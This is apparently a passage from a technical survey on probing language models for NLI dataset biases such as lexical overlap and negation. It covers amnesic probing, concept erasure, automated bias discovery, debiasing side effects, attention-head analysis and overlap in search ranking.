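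The control is imperfect because a parser chose the sentences, and its tense labels agreed with SentEval's only 89% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues therefore also built an artificial task with strings of the letters a, b and c. A premise entails a hypothesis if both start with the same letter, a or b, and the probe has to detect whether a string contains a c. In one dataset they inserted the c into half of the strings at random. In another, they inserted it into both strings whenever the label was entailment. Two more datasets had weaker regularities. The probe detected the c well above chance in all four datasets, including the one where the c was inserted at random.

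Smaller networks did the task equally well but encoded the c less clearly, whichever dataset they learned from. This is the closest these experiments come to showing that an encoder can fail to record a bias in its training data. The DCT models of Lyu and colleagues also suggest this, since they learned from much the same biased pairs as ordinary BERT, but less information about overlap can be extracted from their representations.

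These encoders process each sentence separately, so the results apply more directly to NegWords than to Overlap. Word vectors can carry negation into the encoding, as they do tense, whether or not the task needs it. Overlap requires comparing the sentences, but a probe can still recover it fairly well from BERT even before fine-tuning.

A control dataset could test whether the bias causes the further rise in probe accuracy after fine-tuning. It could leave out MNLI's full-overlap pairs, which make up only 2.4% of the training data by Mendelson and Belinkov's count. If an encoder trained on the rest gave the same probe score, the link between full overlap and entailment would not explain the rise. A stricter test would also balance the labels at each lower level of overlap, because partial overlap correlates with entailment too.

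### Removing the property from the vector

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether a model uses a property. They erased the property from BERT's last-layer vectors with INLP, passed the edited vectors to the layer that predicts words, and measured the change in accuracy. If that layer uses the property, accuracy should fall more than it does after removing the same number of random directions.

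Before the removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly because the words were visible in the input. The table gives the results for six properties.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
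| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information does not harm word prediction. Removing information about grammatical relations almost destroys word prediction, but it also removes 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions does nearly as much damage.

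Elazar and colleagues report almost no correlation (0.085) between probe accuracy and a property's importance. They tested only six properties, which is too few to establish that no correlation exists, but the results for phrase boundaries are enough to show that a high score does not imply use.

However, the result holds only for one task and one part of the network. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from removing random directions. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but no longer use them in the last one.

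A model can also use information that a probe predicts only at chance. Elazar and colleagues write that it can't, which is too strong if we mean the whole model. In one of the artificial tasks of Joshi and colleagues, a 2 anywhere in the sequence reverses the label. Suppose an encoder solved this task perfectly and stored only the answer. If both labels were equally common with and without a 2, and half the sequences contained one, a probe for the 2 would score 50%, although adding or removing a 2 would flip every prediction.

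### When the probe detects something else

Erasure depends on the probe finding the right direction. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can miss it even under ideal conditions. In the paper's setting, some entries of the vector carry only the property and others only the task, and the property entries are enough to predict the property perfectly. A linear probe trained to maximize its margin (the distance from its boundary to the nearest example) will still use the task entries if they separate the examples closest to the boundary.

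For example, a representation could have two numbers for each pair, the first positive for entailment and the second positive for full overlap.

| Pair | Vector | Distance, overlap only | Distance, both numbers | Vector after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, entailed | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| No overlap, not entailed | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| Overlap, not entailed | (−1, 3) | 3 | 1.41 | (−2, 2) |
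| No overlap, entailed | (1, −3) | 3 | 1.41 | (2, −2) |

A probe that uses only the second number classifies all four pairs correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two numbers also classifies them all correctly, with a larger margin of 1.41, so training selects it. INLP then erases the direction (1, 1), which carries as much information about entailment as about overlap. A classification layer that had used only the first number, and so had never relied on overlap, can no longer label the first two pairs. In amnesic probing, this drop in accuracy would be taken as evidence that the model used overlap. A second round of erasure would remove the only remaining direction, and with it all remaining information about the task.

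Kumar and colleagues saw both problems in experiments on MNLI, two other text tasks and synthetic data. The more strongly the property correlated with the label, the more task information INLP removed, until the classifier was guessing at random. When the original classifier did not use the property, INLP either lowered its accuracy or made it use the property.

The proof assumes that a probe can reach perfect accuracy from the property alone, but the probes for overlap and negation rarely exceed 95%. This makes the problem worse for these two properties, because a correlated feature such as the predicted label can then raise the probe's accuracy as well as its margin. Training the erasing probes on pairs with the same mix of labels in both classes should reduce it.

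Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tried to measure how much correlated features can contribute to a probe's accuracy on images. They trained linear probes to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses, in the vectors of ResNet50, an image classifier. For each object, they collected images without it that the probe had wrongly flagged, then trained a second probe to separate these false alarms from other images without the object. The second probes were never trained on images of their objects, but they detected them with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the original probes.

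The two probes also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean the same direction). The probes for *sink* and *toilet*, which tend to occur in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Some of this similarity between the two probes comes from the method, because the first probe chose the second one's examples. Each probe was also trained on only 100 images, so it could pick up accidental features more easily than a probe trained on the thousands of pairs in most bias datasets. The accuracies are therefore a reason for caution about probes in general, but they don't provide an estimate for Overlap.

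The same test would be easy to run on sentence pairs. An Overlap probe with 88.8% accuracy should produce tens of thousands of false alarms on MNLI's training pairs. Reading a sample would show whether most have nearly full overlap, short hypotheses or an entailment label.

### Finding patterns and editing them out

The UNMASK method of Ravuru and Srivastava avoids the vector altogether by editing the text. It also searches for biases that nobody has named in advance:

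1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 MNLI training pairs without their labels, in batches of 40, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks how each function behaves on the pairs that inspired it, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. Removing failures and near-duplicates reduces 625 candidates to 172.
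3. A statistical test looks for patterns that occur unusually often with one label. The association must appear in 70% of the pairs and again in the other 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. Patterns that cover nearly all examples of a label or barely predict it are dropped, and the ten with the highest scores remain.
4. For pairs that have a pattern but not its usual label, the method checks whether the model predicts that label more often than it does without the pattern.
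5. GPT-4o makes a small edit that turns the function's value to false without changing the correct label. Qwen3-32B judges the label of the edited pair without being told the original.

The odds ratio divides the odds of the label when the pattern is present by the odds when it is absent. The last step measures the average change in the probability that the model gives to the label associated with the pattern:

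Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair).

Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as used if this probability falls by more than three percentage points and the change is significant at the 1% level. All ten patterns passed step 4 for both BERT and RoBERTa, but only nine passed step 5 for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The pairs in the table are those available for the last test, and the changes are for BERT, in percentage points.

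| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Change | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words are shared | entailment | 3.1 | 141 | −11.4 | both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
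| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | −8.6 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
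| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is good evidence that the same biased data can produce different kinds of reliance. The last row is less clear. Its pattern has the highest odds ratio and appears to affect neither model, but BERT's probability falls by 7.4 points, more than for two patterns that count as used. With only 27 pairs, the test would detect an effect of this size about one time in three.

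The odds ratio is very uncertain. The published coverage and precision imply that this pattern occurred only about six times in the held-out pairs, five of them contradictions, so the odds ratio's 95% interval runs from about 1 to nearly 90. The safer conclusion is that Ravuru and Srivastava have not shown that BERT uses the pattern.

Sentiment classification gives a clearer case of a model not relying on a regularity in its data. In two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, the method found words such as "superb" and "terrible" with odds ratios averaging about 5. Editing these words out while preserving the sentiment changed BERT's average probability by less than one point, and none of the 13 patterns with enough examples passed the test. BERT presumably recognized the sentiment from the rest of the review. This experiment used a single training run.

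The effects in the table also overlap. When several patterns occur in one pair, the editor removes them together where it can. If the premise contains "every" and the hypothesis contains "never", deleting "never" can switch off four of the ten functions at once. The nine confirmed patterns are therefore not nine independent shortcuts, and each change is an upper bound on what that pattern contributes.

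Some edits may also change the correct label. A reviewer checked 50 edited NLI pairs and found five doubtful cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely". If such cases lowered the probability by 60 points each, they alone would lower the average by six points. This explanation is less likely for the three patterns that only BERT uses, because RoBERTa's predictions barely changed on the same edited pairs.

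The functions could serve directly as probing properties, since each computes a value from the text alone. Ravuru and Srivastava did not train probes on them, but doing so would give an odds ratio, a compression score and an effect on predictions for the same property, so all three claims could be compared. However, the negation function does not convert capitals to lowercase, so it misses the "No" in "No guests danced". None of the ten functions requires full overlap, the condition under which Rajaee and colleagues found the sharp change in BERT's behavior.

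The study also shows that erasure can remove much more than an edit does. Erasing the directions of the confirmed patterns with LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points. On IMDB, erasing eight patterns that had appeared unused in the edits lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%. The likely reason, which Kumar and colleagues describe, is that reviews containing "superb" are mostly positive, so the direction that separates them from other reviews also contains sentiment in general.

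### Debiasing can shift a model to another bias

Even a behavioral test can mislead if it covers only one bias. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) uses six tasks, three with number sequences and three with English sentences, and each task contains two biases. The researchers debiased BERT against the first bias, a particular word or number that indicates the label. The second, hidden bias was a match between the two inputs, such as both ending in the same number.

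They measured reliance as the probability that the model's prediction agrees with the label the bias suggests. A value of 0.5 means no reliance, because each bias was independent of the correct answer in this test. The table shows three of the tasks. The accuracy figures come from a test set with neither bias, where chance is about 50%.

| Task | Method | Targeted bias | Hidden bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
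| Which sequence starts with the larger number? | None | 0.99 | 0.53 | 94.5% |
| | PoE | 0.50 | 0.60 | 94.0% |
| Are two words synonyms or antonyms? | None | 0.90 | 0.75 | 67.6% |
| | PoE | 0.50 | 1.00 | 70.1% |
| Whom does a pronoun refer to? | None | 0.92 | 0.73 | 50.2% |
| | PoE | 0.48 | 1.00 | 50.6% |

PoE removes nearly all reliance on the targeted bias, so the model would score very well on a challenge set for that bias. But on the pronoun task, the model has only replaced one shortcut with another and still can't do the task. PoE and reweighting increased reliance on the hidden bias in all six tasks, but confidence regularization did so in only three, so the paper's statement that debiasing "consistently" has this effect is too broad.

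Debiasing worked best when the model could learn the task. In a version of the number comparison without the hidden bias, reweighting raised accuracy from 86.7% to 95.5%. On the hardest tasks, accuracy stayed near chance even when the targeted bias was the only one in the data. PoE and reweighting worked better with more training data, while noisy labels made the debiased models rely more on the hidden bias. These datasets are small and constructed, but a model debiased against overlap on MNLI could similarly start relying on negation, because that shortcut fits about half of the counterexamples to the overlap rule.

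### A combined test for lexical overlap

A study of overlap can combine a probe, a behavioral test and two interventions, using the same function for Overlap throughout:

1. **Count the bias.** Count MNLI's full-overlap pairs by label, and compare them with the other pairs.
2. **Probe the encoder.** Train an Overlap probe on pairs with the same mix of labels in both classes. Compare its score with the label and length baselines, and with the scores for pre-trained BERT and for an encoder trained on a control dataset.
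3. **Test the predictions.** Measure how often the model predicts entailment for non-entailed pairs with full overlap, and for similar pairs with one new word. Use MNLI or SNLI pairs as well as HANS, whose constructions may be unfamiliar.
4. **Edit the text.** Replace one word of the hypothesis with a synonym so that Overlap changes from 1 to 0, and record the probability of entailment. Then replace a second word, which leaves Overlap at 0.
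5. **Edit the vector.** Erase overlap using pairs with matched labels, and compare the effect with that of removing as many random directions.

Step 4 could use these hypotheses for the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor". None of them follows from the premise, and the probabilities are invented.

| Hypothesis | Overlap | Probability of entailment |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor paid the actor. | 1 | 0.90 |
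| The physician paid the actor. | 0 | 0.40 |
| The physician paid the performer. | 0 | 0.35 |

The first edit lowers the probability by 0.50 and the second by 0.05. The second drop is roughly the effect of a synonym alone, so about 0.45 of the first drop comes from losing full overlap. If both edits lowered the probability equally, the model might be reacting to the synonyms or to the share of matching words. The researcher should make the same edits to entailed pairs, and to a separate set of pairs with negation in case the model has switched to that shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava could not confirm an effect with 27 edited pairs. About 120 would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the same size relative to its variation.

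Comparing accuracy on the two labels in step 5 helps to distinguish a shortcut from a useful feature. Erasing a shortcut should raise accuracy on non-entailed full-overlap pairs and lower it on entailed ones. Erasing a feature that the model uses to compare the sentences soundly should lower accuracy on both.

The probe and the text edits can then agree or disagree:

| Probe, compared with baselines | Effect of losing full overlap | Likely explanation |
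|---|---|---|
| Well above | Large | The vector encodes overlap, and the prediction depends on it |
| Well above | Near zero | The vector encodes overlap, but the prediction does not depend on it |
| No better | Large | The model uses overlap before the last layer, or encodes it in a form that a linear probe misses |
| No better | Near zero | Neither test gives evidence of encoding or use |

Mendelson and Belinkov's debiased models seem to lie between the first two rows. Their probe scores are high, and they still misclassify at least a quarter of the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS. Text edits would show how many of those errors come from the overlap itself and how many from the unfamiliar grammar.

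## How do the tasks change for other encoders, larger models and other paired texts?

Mendelson and Belinkov probed a single vector in which BERT had already combined the two sentences. An encoder that processes each sentence separately has no such vector, and a decoder language model produces one for every token at every layer. The probing property can stay the same in both cases, but the probe's input changes. A linear probe given the wrong input cannot detect overlap.

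### Two vectors instead of one

Let u be the premise's vector and v the hypothesis's. The simplest input is the two vectors end to end, from which a linear probe computes

z = a · u + c · v + b.

Each sentence adds its own amount to z, so the probe can't compare them. Suppose we use "The dog slept" and "The cat slept" as both premises and hypotheses. Overlap is 1 for the two matching pairs and 0 for the other two. But whatever vectors the encoder produces,

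z(dog, dog) + z(cat, cat) = z(dog, cat) + z(cat, dog),

so the probe can't give both matching pairs a positive score and both mismatched pairs a negative one. It gets at most three of the four right.

The difference u − v is no better, because a linear probe on the two vectors could already compute it. A probe can detect a mismatch from either the absolute difference |u − v| or the elementwise product u ⊙ v, but both are the same whichever sentence comes first. "The old dog slept" contains every word of "The dog slept", but the reverse is false, so a probe that receives only |u − v| or only u ⊙ v must get one order wrong.

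Adding v to the product solves the problem, at least for an idealized encoder that sets entry i to 1 if the sentence contains word i and to 0 otherwise. The number of distinct hypothesis words missing from the premise is then

m = Σᵢ vᵢ − Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ,

which is a weighted sum of the entries of v and u ⊙ v. A probe with z = 1/2 − m is positive only if no word is missing. Both vectors together with |u − v| also work, because (|uᵢ − vᵢ| + vᵢ − uᵢ)/2 is 1 for a missing word and 0 otherwise.

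| Input to the linear probe | Separates matched from mismatched pairs | Separates the two orders | Computes Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and v | no | yes | no |
| u − v | no | yes | no |
| \|u − v\| | yes | no | no |
| u ⊙ v | yes | no | no |
| v and u ⊙ v | yes | yes | yes |
| u, v and \|u − v\| | yes | yes | yes |

Real encoders compress tens of thousands of words into a few hundred numbers, so an entry doesn't stand for a word and the product matches words only roughly. A *bilinear probe*, which computes uᵀWv, can compare any entry of u with any entry of v. But with 768 entries per vector, W has 589,824 weights, several times the number of pairs in the largest of Mendelson and Belinkov's probing datasets. The probe could therefore memorize a great deal, so it would need a control task.

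A high score also means something different here because the probe compares the two sentences. It shows that the vectors preserve enough information about their words for that comparison. The score on u and v alone is a useful baseline because it reflects clues such as sentence length but not word matching. NegWords hardly changes because it depends only on v.

*Latent Terms* (2026) argues that a vocabulary is easy to extract from dense retrievers, search models that encode the query and the document separately. This gives some reason to expect that separate vectors preserve words well, though encoders trained for other purposes may preserve less.

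### Choosing a vector in a decoder

In a decoder such as Llama, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The first token, whose vector BERT uses to summarize the pair, would therefore have the same vector for every pair. The last token is the natural replacement. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to classify MNLI pairs from the last token's vector, but they did not train a probe on it.

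Another option is to average each layer's vectors over all the input tokens. Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan (2024) did this in *Probing Ranking LLMs* for decoders that score how relevant a document is to a query, and found that taking the maximum of each entry across tokens worked about as well.

For NLI with the premise first, pooling only the hypothesis tokens makes more sense, because the premise tokens contain nothing about the hypothesis. The choice between average and maximum pooling may then matter. Suppose one entry of each token's vector is 1 if the word is new and 0 if it has occurred before. The average of that entry is the share of new words, which suits a graded overlap property, while the maximum shows whether any word is new, which suits the strict overlap property.

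If the hypothesis comes first, the vectors for its tokens can't encode whether the premise contains them, so the model has to keep track of the unmatched words until the premise ends. This is evidently possible, because Chowdhury and colleagues put the query before the document and could read from the vectors how many query words the document contained. A researcher should still test both orders, since changing the order changes the model's computation but not the sentences or the property value.

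Decoders also have more layers and wider vectors. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per token, so a linear probe has over five times as many weights as one for BERT-base. This difference in probe size could partly explain differences in compression between the two models. Projecting both sets of vectors to the same number of dimensions would make the comparison fairer. The researcher should also choose the layer on validation pairs, because the best of 32 test scores is partly luck.

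For a model that has not been fine-tuned, the prompt can also affect the results. If the prompt includes worked examples, a hypothesis word may match a word in one of them but none in the premise. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a vector taken afterwards may only reflect what the model wrote about the two sentences. A vector taken just before the reasoning starts is safer for testing what the model encoded while reading.

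### Do larger models still follow the overlap heuristic?

Larger models clearly did better in the first generation. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on the lexical overlap part of HANS after one epoch and after six. The table gives median percent accuracy over six runs, and the last column averages the two medians.

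| Model | Epochs | Entailed | Not entailed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59.4 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 |

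Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap by the gap between the two accuracies. With longer training, the gap for BERT-base falls from 93.7 to 18.5 points, but the average of the two accuracies stays close to chance. The gap shrinks mostly because the model predicts entailment less often, and the model does not get much better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. The other three models do get better at telling them apart.

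They suspect that the advantage of size comes from pre-training. Large models predicted improbable sentences much better than small ones, with 15% to 33% lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error), but predicted probable sentences only slightly better. This ability might help large models learn from the few training pairs that contradict the overlap rule, though the evidence is indirect. The benefit of size was less consistent for paraphrase detection, where the gap for fully trained RoBERTa was slightly larger in the large model (70.9 points) than in the base model (68.2).

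Later decoders did not simply continue the trend. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prompted chat models to solve HANS without fine-tuning them. The table shows percent accuracy on overlap pairs that are not entailments.

| Model | No examples | Three examples | No examples, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 40.0 | 75.3 | 46.0 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 42.2 | 48.5 | 74.6 |
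| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 40.7 | 3.6 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.2 | 84.7 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 |

The 70B model labeled nearly every overlap pair as entailment when the prompt included three examples from MNLI. When asked to reason step by step and given no examples, the same model got most of the non-entailed pairs right. A probe result for a prompted decoder therefore applies to a particular model with a particular prompt.

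Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, both with and without examples. For overlap, the LLaMA results support this only with examples. Without them, the three sizes score within about two points of each other. Mistral's 96.2% needs a caveat, because the model got only 53.9% of the entailed pairs right. GPT-4 did well on both entailed and non-entailed pairs, but was weaker on the non-entailed subsequence pairs, where it scored 61.3% to 73.5% depending on the prompt.

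In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) report that GPT-4o, given no examples, scored 82% on all of HANS and 91% on MNLI. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised the HANS score to 87% but lowered the MNLI score to 75%. They attribute both changes to the model predicting non-entailment more often, so here too a better HANS score did not mean better inference.

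Modern decoders can still label most non-entailed HANS pairs as entailed after fine-tuning. Gao, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (September 2026). Both models reached about 92% or more on MNLI and over 99% on entailed HANS pairs, but only 39.2% and 45.1% on non-entailed ones. BERT-base averaged 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs in a 2026 experiment by Ravuru and Srivastava. The decoder figures cover all three HANS heuristics, so we can't compare them directly with that result or with RoBERTa's.

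Gao and colleagues then added written advice to the training loss:

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋).

L₀ is the ordinary loss, L₊ is the loss when a correct description of the task precedes the pair, and L₋ is the loss when a misleading description precedes it. Minimizing L makes the correct label more likely after a correct description and less likely after a misleading one. With no description in the test prompt, accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose to 47.5% and 50.3%, but at least half of the errors remained.

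Low overlap may also still cause errors. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy on NLI pairs with metaphors tended to be lower when the sentences shared less text. This resembles the reverse bias that Rajaee and colleagues found in BERT. However, it is only a correlation, and harder pairs may simply share fewer words.

None of these studies covers the frontier models of late 2026, so the size of the problem there is an open question.

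### The attention heads behind overlap

A probe shows that a vector contains information about overlap, but not which part of the network put it there. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked for the source in BERT's attention heads, the units in each layer that pass information between tokens. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, then searched for smaller subnetworks that made nearly the same predictions. They ran the search with 12 random seeds at each of two subnetwork sizes.

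Subnetworks with half the components removed stayed within about 3% of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on one kind of HANS pair ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. Subnetworks with 70% removed still had 74% to 76% accuracy on MNLI but lost almost all ability to resist the HANS heuristics.

Nine of BERT's 144 heads remained in every subnetwork, and Bhaskar and colleagues call these the *heuristic core*. Four of the nine mostly link a word in one sentence to the same word in the other, which is what a model needs to detect overlap.

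Removing these heads made the model less robust. The full model correctly rejected 86.7% of HANS pairs that swap subject and object. Replacing the output of one core head, in layer 4, with its average value lowered this to 45.4%. Doing the same to three core heads lowered it to 3.6%, while accuracy on MNLI fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%.

The rest of the network apparently uses the word matches to work out who did what to whom. This strongly supports the view of Joshi and colleagues that overlap is a feature the model needs. It is also a reason to probe early layers, because the three heads are in layers 2 to 4 and later layers may transform or discard their output.

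Two of these three heads also had the largest effect in a BERT model trained to detect duplicate questions. They may therefore already match words before fine-tuning, which would help explain why a probe can detect overlap in pre-trained BERT.

RoBERTa gave similar but weaker results. The results for GPT-2, a small decoder, were less clear. Removing some of its shared heads improved accuracy on a HANS subset and removing others reduced it, perhaps because some heads support a shortcut towards contradiction. Bhaskar and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to models with seven billion parameters or more.

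### Biases in data written by language models

Language models now generate some of the NLI data that people used to write, which may change the biases in it. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned a second Llama-2-7B on MNLI to generate new pairs for a given label, and counted full overlap in 1.8 million of them.

| Data | Label | Pairs | With full overlap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | entailment | 130,541 | 2,139 | 1.64% |
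| MNLI | neutral | 130,573 | 69 | 0.05% |
| MNLI | contradiction | 130,608 | 172 | 0.13% |
| Model-written | entailment | 631,992 | 24,360 | 3.85% |
| Model-written | neutral | 562,822 | 690 | 0.12% |
| Model-written | contradiction | 624,999 | 1,504 | 0.24% |

Full overlap is about twice as common in the model-written data as in MNLI, but it predicts the label only slightly better. Entailments make up 91.7% of the pairs with full overlap, compared with 89.9% in MNLI. In most settings, further training on model-written pairs gave somewhat lower HANS accuracy than further training on MNLI pairs, but it did not consistently make the models worse than they were before. Accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs fell towards zero only when the training pairs were artificially selected so that every entailment had full overlap and no other pair did.

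The MNLI counts add up to 2,380 overlapping pairs. This is close to McCoy and colleagues' count, so Mendelson and Belinkov's much larger count now looks like the outlier.

The model-written pairs could support a much larger probing dataset balanced by both overlap and label, because they include 2,194 overlapping pairs labeled neutral or contradiction, nine times as many as MNLI. However, Zhang and Pavlick kept the labels they had requested without checking them, so a person would have to verify the labels first.

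Cues in the hypothesis alone change more. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) studied these cues in model-written data, and *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) then compared three model-written datasets with SNLI. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one model's data did much better on another model's data than on SNLI, which suggests that text from different language models shares cues that are absent from the text SNLI's annotators wrote.

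One such habit is to begin entailed hypotheses with "There". The study suggests that the models copied this from examples in their prompts, much as SNLI's workers seem to have picked up "outdoors" from their instructions. A list of give-away words made for SNLI, such as the one behind NegWords, may therefore miss the main cues in model-written data. Researchers should count the give-away words again for each new dataset.

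### Overlap as evidence in search

Search ranking is also a paired-text task, in which a system scores how relevant a document is to a query. In this task, shared words are a valid reason for a higher score. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) lists among the field's standard principles that, other things being equal, a document with more occurrences of the query's words should rank higher.

BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s that is still competitive, makes word matching the whole basis of the score:

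BM25(q, d) = Σ_(t ∈ q) IDF(t) · f(t, d)(k₁ + 1) / ( f(t, d) + k₁K_d ).

Here f(t, d) is how often the query word t occurs in document d, and IDF(t) gives more weight to words that few documents contain. The constant k₁ limits how much repetition raises the score, and K_d corrects for document length. A query word that is missing from the document adds nothing to the score.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether neural rankers encode quantities such as coverage, the share of query words that occur in the document. They fine-tuned or obtained four rankers based on Llama and Pythia models and ran them on documents that BM25 had retrieved for 500 queries. They then used regression probes to predict 19 features, including coverage, from each layer's averaged vectors.

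Coverage is the same function as the graded overlap of Rajaee and colleagues, with the query as the hypothesis and the document as the premise. The probes explained 95% to 98% of the variation in coverage (R² of 0.95 to 0.98) for all four rankers. In the 7B Llama-2 ranker, they predicted coverage increasingly well from the first layer to the last.

The linear probe could not predict the BM25 score from the rankers' representations, although BM25 also depends on matching words. The rankers may combine word matches with meaning in another way, or encode the score in a form that a linear probe misses. A negative R² means only that the probe predicts worse than always guessing the average, though the paper takes it as a sign of negative correlation.

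Chowdhury and colleagues report high scores for coverage, but they don't report probing the same models before fine-tuning, so coverage may already have been readable without ranking data. They also don't mention keeping all the documents for a query in the same split. If the test queries also occurred in training, a probe could have used what it had learned about each query.

To check whether the rankers use the information, they estimated how much the neurons that tracked the features contributed to ranking quality. Groups of these neurons ranked in the 95th percentile for 79 of 100 query-document pairs in the 7B model and 84 of 100 in the 13B model. This is better evidence of use than probe scores alone, although they approximated the contribution rather than measuring it by intervening on the neurons.

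A researcher might suspect a shortcut if a probe found the same R² in an NLI model, but we would expect it in a well-designed ranker. Edits that test whether a model uses the probed information should also affect the two kinds of model differently. *Pathway to Relevance* adds one more query word to a document, which should normally raise the document's score. In NLI, a good model's prediction should stay the same when replacing a word with a synonym lowers the overlap.

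A probe for dataset bias in ranking would need a different property, such as document length, which is not by itself evidence that a document answers a query. Chowdhury and colleagues could read length from the 13B ranker's vectors for MS MARCO, the collection used in training, but not for other collections, and they suspect overfitting. Testing whether length affects the ranking would require adding irrelevant text to documents and measuring how much their scores change beyond what BM25's length correction would justify.
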